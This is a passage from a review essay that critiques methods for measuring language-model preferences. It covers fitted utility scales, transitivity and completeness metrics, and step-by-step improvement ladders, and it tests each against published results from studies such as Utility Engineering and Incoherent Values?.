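A further limitation is that the variance belongs to an outcome, whereas vagueness usually belongs to a pair. Recall the car (A), the car with a fuel card (A+), the holiday (B) and the holiday with a restaurant voucher (B+). Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 within each kind, as between A+ and A or B+ and B, and of 5 across kinds, as between A+ and B or B+ and A. With independent draws, the squared noise in a comparison is the sum of the two outcomes' variances. Adding up the two comparisons within kinds gives

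> (σ(A+)² + σ(A)²) + (σ(B+)² + σ(B)²) = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72

The two comparisons across kinds contain the same four variances as the two within kinds, paired differently, so they must have the same total. But they should add up to 25 + 25 = 50. No set of variances can meet both requirements, so the fit must overstate the noise in comparisons between similar options, understate it between dissimilar ones, or both. The fitted variances would therefore not clearly show that a model's comparisons were sharp within kinds and vague across them.

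Mazeika and colleagues repeated the fit at other temperatures, in other languages and with other wordings, but they compared only the fitted means. The published checks on the method therefore don't show how stable the variances are.

### "Completeness" as average confidence

In choice theory, preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues give this definition and acknowledge that an agent could in principle leave some pairs undecided. They use average confidence as a stand-in for completeness. For each pair, they take the share of answers that went to the more popular option, and then average these shares over the pairs. A pair that splits 18 to 2 counts as 90%.

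GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3%. A simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random scored 58.7%, which is above 50% because twenty random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten.

Average confidence measures decisiveness, which neither requires complete preferences nor follows from them. Someone who values all 500 outcomes equally has complete preferences, since indifference counts as a ranking, but would score no better than the random model if they chose by flipping a coin. Someone who cannot rank cars against holidays could still score 100% by following a rule for such cases, such as picking whichever comes first in the alphabet. Because the prompt allows only "A" or "B", a model cannot answer that it has no ranking between two outcomes.

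A rise in average confidence could therefore mean that gaps in the ranking have closed, that the values have moved further apart, that the noise has fallen or that position bias has weakened. Mazeika and colleagues concede that confidence alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent or arranged at random, and they use other measures to find out.

### Coherence and model scale

To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the choices formed a cycle. They report that the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. They give a higher rate for GPT-4o, about 2.5%, in a comparison where the random model's rate was about 33%.

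They also tested whether the fitted scale could predict choices on randomly drawn pairs that were left out of the fitting. For each pair, they predicted that the outcome with the higher mean would win. This matched the model's majority choice on 92.0% of the pairs for GPT-4o and on 50.3% for the random model. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices are not just noise, since choices without any order would not be predictable.

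The claim about scale comes from comparing these figures across models. "Scale" here means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, which the researchers use as a measure of capability.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Logarithm of the rate of circular choices | −0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
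| Error in valuing gambles | −0.87 |

The last row comes from a test of expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted value of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' fitted values. The two were closer in models with higher test scores. This checks consistency across different questions, because the fit does not require a gamble's value to equal that average.

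The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the activity that its description alone produced. In the smallest Llama model they tested, the probe predicted choices little better than chance, but in larger models its accuracy approached that of the fitted scale. So larger models appear to encode something about an outcome's rank before they compare it with anything.

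These trends are compatible with a definite ranking that becomes more coherent as models improve, but they could partly have a simpler cause. A more capable model might have the same ranking as a weaker one but larger gaps between its scores for "A" and "B", as if someone had lowered the temperature. Its average confidence would then rise, its circular choices would become rarer, and its choices would be easier to predict. Weaker position bias would move the measures in the same direction, and Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models. Experiments that improve one option in steps have since challenged the claim that coherence grows with scale.

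### Why held-out accuracy says little about near ties

Most random pairs are easy to predict. If the 500 outcomes were evenly spaced on a scale, only about one random pair in ten would be separated by less than 5% of the scale's length. Accuracy over random pairs therefore mostly measures how well the scale predicts choices between outcomes that are far apart.

A chooser can score high with little fine ranking. For example, a hypothetical chooser sorts the 500 outcomes into a few levels of equal size, from terrible to excellent. It always picks the outcome on the higher level and flips a coin when both are on the same level. The table gives its expected scores on random pairs and triples. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

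| Levels | Random pairs on the same level | Held-out accuracy | Average confidence, 20 answers | Circular choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 98% | 98% | 0.1% |

With ten levels, for example, the fitted scale correctly predicts the choice in the 90% of pairs that span two levels and in half of the remaining 10% by chance, for a total of 95%. Yet this chooser does not rank the 50 outcomes on each level against one another. Its coin flips could express indifference or an inability to compare, and all the scores would be the same either way.

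GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.0% falls between the scores for five and ten levels, so accuracy alone cannot show that GPT-4o ranks outcomes any more finely than this. But GPT-4o may not be a chooser of this kind. It distinguished $1,000 from $10,000 when Mazeika and colleagues asked it about a car and different sums of money, and a real model probably makes some errors on distant pairs and gets some close pairs right.

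An error on a close pair does not show that the scale is wrong, either. Suppose a model picks one outcome over another with a true probability of 0.55, and the fitted scale predicts exactly 0.55. In twenty answers, the other outcome will win the majority about 25% of the time, and the answers will split evenly another 16% of the time, so even a perfect scale can be marked wrong on such a pair. Accuracy also ignores how far a probability is from one half, so a correct prediction at 51% counts the same as one at 99%.

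A more informative test would group the held-out pairs by the gap between their fitted means and compare the predicted and observed choice probabilities in each group. If the scale predicts 60% for a group of close pairs and the model picks the higher-ranked outcome 60% of the time, the scale describes those near ties well. If the model picks it only 50% of the time, the choices do not support the fitted difference. The close pairs that Mazeika and colleagues collected while fitting the scale could supply the data, but a fair test would need to leave some of them out of the fit. Even a good result would not prove that a single ranking produced the choices, and later direct tests have rejected this in some cases.

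### An education study that asked about every pair

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the same method to a narrower subject and asked about every pair. A panel of 23 experts first rated 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that embodied it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. For instance, in one scenario the AI shows several examples and asks the learner to find the pattern, while in a contrasting one it states the rule before giving exercises.

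The resulting 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth put each pair to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times, five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 answers. Asking about every pair rules out selection effects and ensures that the data include all the near ties, but ten answers per pair are too few to locate a near tie precisely.

Autenrieth found no circular choices in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three scenarios, and the fitted scale agreed with the model's majority choice on 92.79% of pairs. Autenrieth appears to have calculated the 92.79% from the same choices used to fit the scale. If so, it measures how well the scale describes those choices and is not directly comparable to the held-out figure of 92.0% for GPT-4o.

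A coarse ranking could produce the near-perfect transitivity. If the hypothetical chooser sorted 144 scenarios into ten levels and flipped coins within them, about 0.2% of its triples would be circular, which is close to the rate for GPT-5.1. Many of the comparisons are also easy. Two-thirds of the pairs contain scenarios of different types, such as one that embodies a principle and one that contradicts a principle. A model that broadly favours good teaching could decide many of these without a fine ranking.

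Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other. It differed from them mainly on questions where they were divided, such as whether an AI should attend to a learner's emotions. Autenrieth concludes that the model takes coherent positions on contested questions rather than staying neutral, and that it prefers emotional responsiveness. Because the prompt offered no neutral answer, only choice probabilities well away from one half on the contested pairs can support this conclusion. Overall transitivity and fit could be just as high if many of those pairs were near ties.

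### Rankings of 3,302 values

A similar scale can describe choices that a model makes implicitly. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim used a public dataset of 43,960 questions written to bring two values into conflict. One question asks for help recovering deleted files in a criminal case, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". The models answered freely, and an automated grader scored how strongly each answer expressed each value.

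For each model, Tim fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to 3,302 values, treating each question as a contest between two of them. He added a term for questions whose wording favoured one side. He tested the scales on 50 random splits of the data, each time fitting to 90% of the questions and predicting the answers to the rest.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
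| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 85.6% |
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |

It is hard to tell from these accuracies how definite each model's values are. Chance affects each contest more than it affected each pair's result in the forced-choice experiments, because a contest depends on a single graded answer rather than ten or twenty answers. If a model favoured the higher-ranked value with a probability of 0.62 in every contest, a scale with exactly the right values would still score only 62%. The low figures for o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o could therefore reflect many near ties, a noisy grader or values that change with the context. Tim warns that the scale assumes transitivity and independence from context, and that real models may satisfy neither.

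In the two experiments, GPT-4o's held-out accuracy was 92.0% on forced choices between outcomes and 63.9% on values in free answers. The gap shows that held-out accuracy depends on the items, the questions and the amount of averaging as well as on the model, so it is not a fixed property of a model's preferences.

Some differences between the models concern sharpness. Tim reports that Grok-4 ranks "dramatic craft" 7.10 units above "narrative restraint", while for GPT-4.1-mini the gap is 1.73 units. On a Bradley-Terry scale, these gaps correspond to choice probabilities of 99.9% and 85%. In a small follow-up, an automated auditor held longer conversations with four models about 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted which value would come out ahead more often than chance, but they were less accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, whose tested pairs tended to have smaller gaps. Tim concludes that a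 ranking is probably informative about a model's priorities when its held-out accuracy is decent and the gap between two values is large, which excludes near ties.

### Sensitivity to expected utility

All these scales mix two questions, what a model values and how reliably it acts on those values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives the second question a parameter of its own, α. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks they are. If η(r) is the expected utility of option r, the probability of choosing it from a menu is

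> P(r) = e^(αη(r)) / (sum of e^(αη(j)) over every option j on the menu)

With two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal α times the difference in their expected utilities. So α is the slope of a choice curve with expected utility instead of money on the horizontal axis. The slope is meaningful only if the utilities have fixed units, and Helzner sets the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen when α is 10, and more than 99% when α is 50. In the limit of large α, the chooser always takes the best option and splits evenly between options that tie for best.

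At the other extreme, when α is 0, the chooser picks every option equally often, regardless of its value. Every pair is then a near tie, so the choices give no information about the ranking. Helzner shows mathematically that beliefs and utilities affect the choices only through expected utility, which is multiplied by α, so they have no effect when α is 0.

The model also cannot represent incomplete preferences. Helzner says the method applies only to standards that rank options by a single number, and excludes theories in which two acceptable options may be incomparable. If a language model's preferences were incomplete, its even choices between incomparable options would tend to lower the estimate of α and would look like poor sensitivity to a complete ranking.

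Even under these assumptions, Helzner recovered α well but beliefs and utilities only weakly in simulations where the true values were known. A chooser may favour an option because it expects a good result or because it puts a high value on a modest one, and the two explanations predict nearly the same choices. Doubling the number of simulated choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%.

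Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using sampling temperature to vary their behaviour. In one task, the models chose which insurance claims to investigate. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns whose contents were more or less uncertain. Each menu had two to four options, and each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures.

The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose on the basis of these assessments, so Helzner describes α as a measure of the whole process of assessment and choice. If temperature affected only the final choice, α should fall fivefold as the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.5, two of the settings for GPT-4o, but temperature could also affect the assessments. The analysis supported a structured effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task and was inconclusive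 in the other two. Helzner attributes the inconclusive results to limited resolution and does not treat them as evidence that temperature had no effect.

A low α can come from random variation in a model's answers, from repeatable departures from the fitted expected utilities, or from both. At a temperature of zero, a model may give almost the same answer every time, but α will still be low if those answers do not follow the fitted utilities. Measuring how often answers flip when the same question is repeated would separate the two sources.

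Comparisons between GPT-4o and Claude are weaker than comparisons between temperatures within one model. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o but only from 0 to 1.0 for Claude, the highest Anthropic's interface allows. If α falls steeply at low temperatures and levels off at higher ones, a straight line fitted over the longer range will have a gentler slope, even if the two models behave identically. Helzner also estimated each model's beliefs from numerical features derived from that model's own written assessments, so the two values of α rest on different descriptions of the same claims and gambles. For these reasons, Helzner does not rank the two models by how rational they are.

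## Experiments that improve one option step by step

Helzner had to estimate a model's utilities and its sensitivity to them from the same choices. An experimenter can avoid this by writing better and worse versions of one outcome and asking the model to choose between each version and the same alternative. A model that ranks the versions in the expected order should choose the better ones at least as often as the worse ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar did this with 100 outcomes and 16 model configurations. They concluded that models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had claimed, and that coherence does not come from scale. Other researchers have similarly varied investments, bargaining offers and payments for inconvenience step by step.

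### Building and checking the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues started from 510 outcomes written for *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a property that could plausibly get better or worse by degrees. They dropped outcomes with no agreed direction of improvement, such as growth in the number of Hindus, and outcomes that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then identified the property that made each remaining outcome worth choosing and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of the outcome. Human reviewers sent 35 of the resulting sets back for revision.

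One of the ladders in *Incoherent Values?* concerns a person's happiness over ten minutes. Tier 4 is the original outcome.

| Tier | What the person feels for ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 7 | Happiness more intense than anything they have felt before |
| 6 | Happiness to match the happiest moment of their life |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness |
| 4 | Happiness |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness |
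| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment |

This process produced 146 ladders, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged in three checks. In the first, it chose between every two tiers of a ladder in both orders, giving 42 answers, and the ladder passed if at least 95% of them matched the intended order. In the second, it looked for signs that a step between adjacent tiers had changed something besides the stated property. In the third, it had to put all seven shuffled tiers in exactly the right order. The first check was passed by 123 ladders, the second by 124 and the third by 109, and 100 ladders passed all three.

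The second check was lenient because Ajayi and colleagues wanted strong evidence before discarding a ladder. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed outright, and they kept another 115 that gave inconclusive results, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders were inconclusive. This is less of a problem because 15 of the 16 configurations also chose between the tiers directly. If a model prefers tier 5 to tier 4 for any reason, and its choices follow a single noise-free ranking, that preference must carry over to its comparisons with other outcomes.

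A bigger limitation is that Ajayi and colleagues excluded sums of money because they vary only in quantity. Money would have given steps of known size. Nobody knows how much better "notably strong" happiness is than ordinary happiness, or whether that step is larger than a step on a ladder about the US economy, so the slopes of curves on different ladders can't be compared.

### Comparing every tier with the same 30 outcomes

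The models compared each tier of each ladder with the same 30 outcomes, one of which was saving a single alligator from death. They answered every pair 20 times at temperature zero, ten times in each order. Each model therefore gave about 420,000 answers, which produced 3,000 curves of seven choice probabilities each.

The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next. When Ajayi and colleagues compared the happiness ladder with the alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, picked the person's happiness less often at tier 4 than at tier 3, and less often at tier 7 than at tier 6. Either drop alone disqualifies the curve. If a model prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator's life, and the alligator's life to ordinary happiness, its preferences are circular.

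Because one small dip fails a whole curve, Ajayi and colleagues added three more forgiving measures:

- Isotonic regression finds the steadily rising or steadily falling curve that lies closest to the seven points. Its R-squared is the share of the variation that this curve accounts for, so a mostly rising curve with a small dip still scores close to 1.
- The Jonckheere-Terpstra test takes the individual answers and asks whether the model picks the outcome more often at higher tiers than chance would explain.
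- A prediction test fits a formula to 80% of a ladder's 210 pairs and predicts the rest.

The formula in the prediction test is

> log-odds of picking the ladder outcome = α + β(t − 4) + γ(c)

Here t is the tier, β is how much each extra tier adds to the log-odds, and γ(c) allows for some comparison outcomes being harder to beat than others. The score is the probability that the formula gives a higher prediction to a random answer that picked the ladder outcome than to a random answer that rejected it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ajayi and colleagues also shuffled the tier labels 200 times, refitting the formula each time, to see how well it predicts from the comparison outcomes alone.

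Of all these quantities, β comes closest to measuring sharpness, but the published tables give only the prediction scores.

### What the ladders found

In direct comparisons between tiers, the models' choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. But against the 30 comparison outcomes, only 59.5% of their curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

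Scores on the less strict measures were much higher. Isotonic R-squared averaged 0.93, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. The prediction score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.66 when the tiers were shuffled. The models clearly responded to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues interpret the gap between the strict and less strict measures as a sense of direction without a consistent ranking.

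The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% exaggerates the gap, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. Six steps that each hold 92% of the time would all hold together only about 60% of the time if they were independent. The paper also reports that models got all 42 direct comparisons on a ladder right in 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54%. When one error is enough to fail a ladder, the models do about as badly in direct comparisons as they do against outside outcomes.

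The table shows strict monotonicity and the share of curves with a significant upward trend for six models, each tested with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant rise, off | Significant rise, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
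| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. In other models the effect was small, and in GLM-4.5 Hybrid it was negative. Size did not predict the results within the GPT-5.4 family, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but three sizes from one company are too few to test this.

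### How a coherent but noisy chooser can fail

The calculations in this and the next three subsections test the main measure in *Incoherent Values?* using the paper's published figures and some invented examples. The paper does not include these calculations.

Suppose a model's true choice probabilities at two neighbouring tiers are 0.50 and 0.60. If an experimenter draws 20 independent answers at each tier, the measured share will fall from the first tier to the second about one time in five. Longer curves have more chances to include a fall. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent curve with choice probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If those were a model's true probabilities, 20 independent answers per tier would produce at least one fall about 60% of the time, and the model would fail the test despite having a definite ranking and only ordinary noise.

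But the answers in this experiment were not independent. At temperature zero a model tends to repeat itself, so ten answers with the options in one order may carry no more information than one. If all ten always match, each curve contains only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. A fall from 1 to 0.5 would then mean that the model reliably reacts against something in the higher tier's wording, not that the result varied by chance.

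Such a reaction could still be noise around a definite ranking, if each description adds its own small, fixed error. On the happiness ladder, tier 4 is a plain sentence from the original list, while the tiers around it describe how the feeling compares with the person's usual moods. A model that slightly favours fuller descriptions could undervalue tier 4 every time. Writing each tier in several ways would average out this kind of error, but asking the same question 20 times would not.

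The repetition also makes significant trends too easy to find with the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, because the test counts ten copies of one answer as ten pieces of evidence. The prediction test is less vulnerable because Ajayi and colleagues put all the answers to a given pair in either the fitting set or the testing set.

The paper's appendix describes a check for whether a dip in a measured curve is sampling noise, but gives no results from it. The check simulates new answers from the measured choice probabilities and counts how many simulated curves never fall. If at least half never fall, it classes the dip as noise. But the measured probabilities already include the dip, so the simulated curves tend to fall there too. If the probabilities are 0.50 and then 0.45, for example, the simulated curve avoids a fall at that step only about 44% of the time. Any curve with a dip will therefore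 score below one half, and the check will class the dip as genuine. A fairer check would simulate answers from the closest curve that never falls and count how often dips as large as the observed ones appear.

A fall also doesn't always imply a circle of preferences. If a model picks tier 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and tier 5 over the alligator 80% of the time, it prefers both tiers to the alligator, and its majority choices are transitive. The models that He and Natenzon study allow such a fall even with a definite ranking, if the better option is also harder to compare. For example, if tier 4 is 1 unit better than the alternative and the noise is 1, the choice probability is 84%. If tier 5 is 1.2 units better but the noise is 1.5, it is 79%. A circle requires the choice probability to drop from above one half to below it. The appendix defines a related measure, which counts curves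 that cross one half significantly more than once, but gives no results for it either.

### What a passing curve can hide

A model that answers "A" regardless of the options would score 100% on strict monotonicity, because all 3,000 of its curves would be flat at 0.5. No tested model behaves like this overall. The 15 configurations with published results for direct comparisons between tiers did well on those comparisons, and GLM-4.5 Base, which has no such result, passed only 10.1% of its curves. But position bias can decide the choice when two outcomes are close, and a series of near ties decided this way would count as a coherent curve.

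A curve that stays at 0 or 1 also passes. A model that prefers saving the alligator to any ten minutes of happiness has a flat curve at 0. That preference is coherent, but the curve doesn't show how finely the model ranks close alternatives, because none of the seven comparisons is close.

The published figures suggest that many curves are of this kind. In Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves never fall, but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend. At least 22% therefore neither fall nor detectably rise, so they are flat or nearly flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant rise in all six models in the table, including the five whose strict monotonicity went up. Some of that increase could come from reasoning making the models firmly favor the same option at every tier, which removes opportunities to dip but does not make the ranking finer.

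The lowest score, that of GLM-4.5 Base, is also hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's choices from its token probabilities but counted the other models' answers. If they kept the exact probabilities, two tiers would almost never tie, and a curve would fail if it dropped by a thousandth. The other models' repeated answers produce many exact ties, all of which pass. In the appendix, they attribute the base model's low score to strong trends in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend, so most of them must rise with small dips along the way.

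### Flat average curves in Claude Opus 4.6

Ajayi and colleagues plotted each model's choice probability at each tier, averaged over the ladders. Most of the lines rise, but those for Claude Opus 4.6 stay almost flat, even though the model agreed with the intended order in over 98% of direct comparisons. This looks like the pattern in the small-improvement argument, where a clear improvement to one option does not settle its comparison with another.

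A flat average near 50% does not show that the individual curves are flat. If half of a model's curves stay at 0% and half at 100%, their average is flat at 50% even though the model is certain about every comparison. Only individual curves that stay flat near 50% would suggest that the model cannot rank the two outcomes. The experimenter would also have to check that the model is not picking "A" regardless of the order in which the outcomes appear, since that also produces an even split.

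The prediction test gives some indirect evidence. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of any model, 0.96, which would be hard to reach if a large share of its choices were even splits. Its score with shuffled tiers, 0.76, was also among the highest, so much of what it chooses depends on which of the 30 outcomes it is comparing, regardless of the tier. Both scores are consistent with a model whose curves mostly lie near 0 or 1 and whose ladders rarely pass through a near tie.

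### Do failures spread evenly across subjects?

Strict monotonicity varied with the subject of the ladder. With reasoning off, it averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the averages were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that if the incoherence were only noisy preference, it would be spread evenly across subjects. They suggest the models are faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training data, which are sharper about religion and freedom than about saving animals.

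The same amount of noise can produce different failure rates, though, because noise changes an answer only when the two options are close. Suppose curves that climb through a near tie pass 40% of the time, as in the example above, and curves stuck at 0 or 1 always pass. If one curve in five passes through a near tie, strict monotonicity will be 88%. If nine in ten do, it will be 46%. Two subjects with the same noise could therefore differ by 42 percentage points. The argument also holds at temperature zero, where a small error in a description can reverse an answer only if the model's scores for "A" and "B" are almost equal.

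The paper doesn't report how many near ties each subject contains, so we can't tell whether this explains the actual differences. A fair comparison would match curves from different subjects by how close they come to one half. The samples are also very small. The figures for religion come from one ladder, those for personal freedom from three, and those for life and species from four. Opus 4.6's score of 43% on religion means it passed 13 of 30 curves. These all use the same seven sentences, so one awkwardly worded tier could cause most of the failures.

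Disagreement in the training data would not by itself explain a fall, either. If a model draws one of several rankings at random each time it chooses, and all of them put tier 5 above tier 4, then any ranking that puts tier 4 above the alligator also puts tier 5 above it. The model therefore cannot pick tier 5 over the alligator less often than it picks tier 4. The true curve also never falls if the model has a vague preference that it resolves in this way, is exactly indifferent, has a definite ranking with the same noise in every comparison, or picks at random within a gap in its ranking.

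Strict monotonicity therefore cannot distinguish between them. Drops in the curve suggest chance, comparisons that differ in difficulty, or a reaction to the wording of particular tiers. The steepness of the curve near one half and any flat stretch there are more informative. An experimenter could measure both with the 100 ladders by focusing on pairs close to a tie and either reading token probabilities or sampling at a temperature above zero.

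### Crossing points between investments

Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster used steps of known size in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter at temperature 1. For the seven models with publicly available weights, Buchanan and Foster read the exact scores for "A" and "B", so these results have no sampling noise. They averaged over both orders of the portfolios to remove position bias.

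One of their tests is for continuity, the requirement that preferences not jump. They took three portfolios that a model ranked a, b and c from best to worst, and moved from c to a through a series of blends of return and risk. They compared each blend with b. At some point the model should switch from preferring b to preferring the blend, and at the switch it should be indifferent. A model passes if it ranks at least one blend no higher than b and at least one no lower.

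All 12 models scored 100% in the main experiment. Buchanan and Foster describe the movement along these paths as smooth, but the test does not establish this. Because each path starts at a portfolio worse than b and ends at one better than b, almost any chooser will rank some blends below b and others above it. A model would also pass if its preference jumped suddenly between two neighbouring blends, crossed back and forth several times, or stayed near one half for a long stretch. The test confirms that a crossing exists, but a model with a sharp ranking and a model with a vague one would both score 100%. Publishing the log-odds for each blend would show the shape of the curves.

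Some failures appeared in variations on the main experiment. With a terser prompt, Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 97.5%. Buchanan and Foster also trained several versions of this model to be nearly indifferent to risk, and those scored between 74% and 97%. In the version they selected, which scored 93%, the log-odds on two paths moved steadily in one direction, and so would have passed a strict monotonicity test, but did not cross zero at any tested blend.

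Another part of the study does measure sharpness. Buchanan and Foster modeled the log-odds of each choice as a linear function of the difference in value between the portfolios, where a portfolio's value is its expected return minus a penalty for risk. Dividing ln(3) by the slope gives the increase in a portfolio's value that would raise a model's probability of choosing it from 50% to 75%, but the paper doesn't calculate this.

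| Model | Slope per percentage point | Improvement from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 3.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 28 points |

Gemma 4 needs an improvement of less than one point in return to choose the better portfolio reliably, while Llama 3.1 would need 28 points, more than the entire range of returns offered (2% to 18%). Yet whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, Llama 3.1 gave it the higher probability. A model can therefore rank options correctly while its choice probabilities stay close to one half.

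These slopes also depend on which portfolios the experimenter offers. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs with random ones, the slope rose in all seven open-weight models, including from 1.48 to 2.03 in Gemma 4. A logistic curve has the same slope everywhere in log-odds, so the real curves cannot be exactly logistic, and a slope fitted over a wide range of differences may be wrong close to a tie. The slope also rose in four smaller models when Buchanan and Foster asked them to explain their reasoning first, roughly doubling in Qwen 3 (8B) but barely changing in Gemma 2.

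The portfolio comparisons also show that models choose by position more often as the options get closer in value. When a model picks the same position in both orders, each option wins once, regardless of content. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded a higher return for a higher risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted values were equal. On a value ladder, choosing by position could therefore produce an even split at many of the tiers closest to a tie, whatever the model's ranking.

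### Thresholds in bargaining

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, normally neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair. An experimenter can raise the offer in steps to find the threshold at which a player starts to accept.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) presented 12 models with nine offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, and ran 20 games at each offer. In a second version, rejecting an offer gave the responder 40 points. This moves the tie to an offer of 40 for a responder who wants as many points as possible, who should reject lower offers and accept higher ones.

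Only R1-Distill had an acceptance threshold of 40 points, the amount it would get by rejecting. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above, so a three-point difference was enough to reverse its choice. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold only from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, although rejection had become more attractive. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

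Qwen3-32B had a clear threshold, but in the wrong place. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf attributes this to a remembered finding that people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. A sharp switch shows that a model treats two neighbouring offers differently, but the model may be relying on a familiar number rather than closely comparing what the options are worth.

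R1-Distill was also the only model in the group trained specifically to reason, which might explain its success, but one model is not enough to tell. The second version of the game also partly tests arithmetic, because a model that misses the new rule will put its threshold in the wrong place even if it ranks sums of points precisely.

### Earlier cut-offs for money and inconvenience

An earlier experiment used much finer steps. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept money in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or suffering pain. They offered 100 sums from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10% larger than the last, and asked about each five times at temperature 1. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and took the sum with 50% acceptance as the model's price.

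For an hour's wait, the price was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, €5.32 for GPT-4o and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models are now old, so the prices matter less here than how sharp the boundaries were. Cedro and colleagues found that the models usually refused below a certain sum and accepted above it, though Gemini's answers about pain, for example, were erratic. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to a single offer, so there was no order of options to reverse, and a general tendency to say yes would have lowered every price.

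The boundaries also had odd breaks. Some models accepted a range of sums but tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, most noticeably DeepSeek-V3 on waiting and Llama 3.3 on hunger. Most of the models also undervalued or turned down offers that involved no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious.

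Both kinds of break would count as failures of strict monotonicity, but they have different explanations. A model that suspects a trick may still rank the offers consistently as it understands them, since free money from a stranger is a different offer from payment for an hour's wait. A refusal at exactly €100 looks more like a reaction to the number itself, and it is easy to spot on a grid of 100 sums because the model accepts the sums on either side. On a seven-step ladder, where every tier is worded differently and has no close variants to compare it with, the same reaction would look like a reversal of the model's values.

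## Experiments that change only the order, labels or wording

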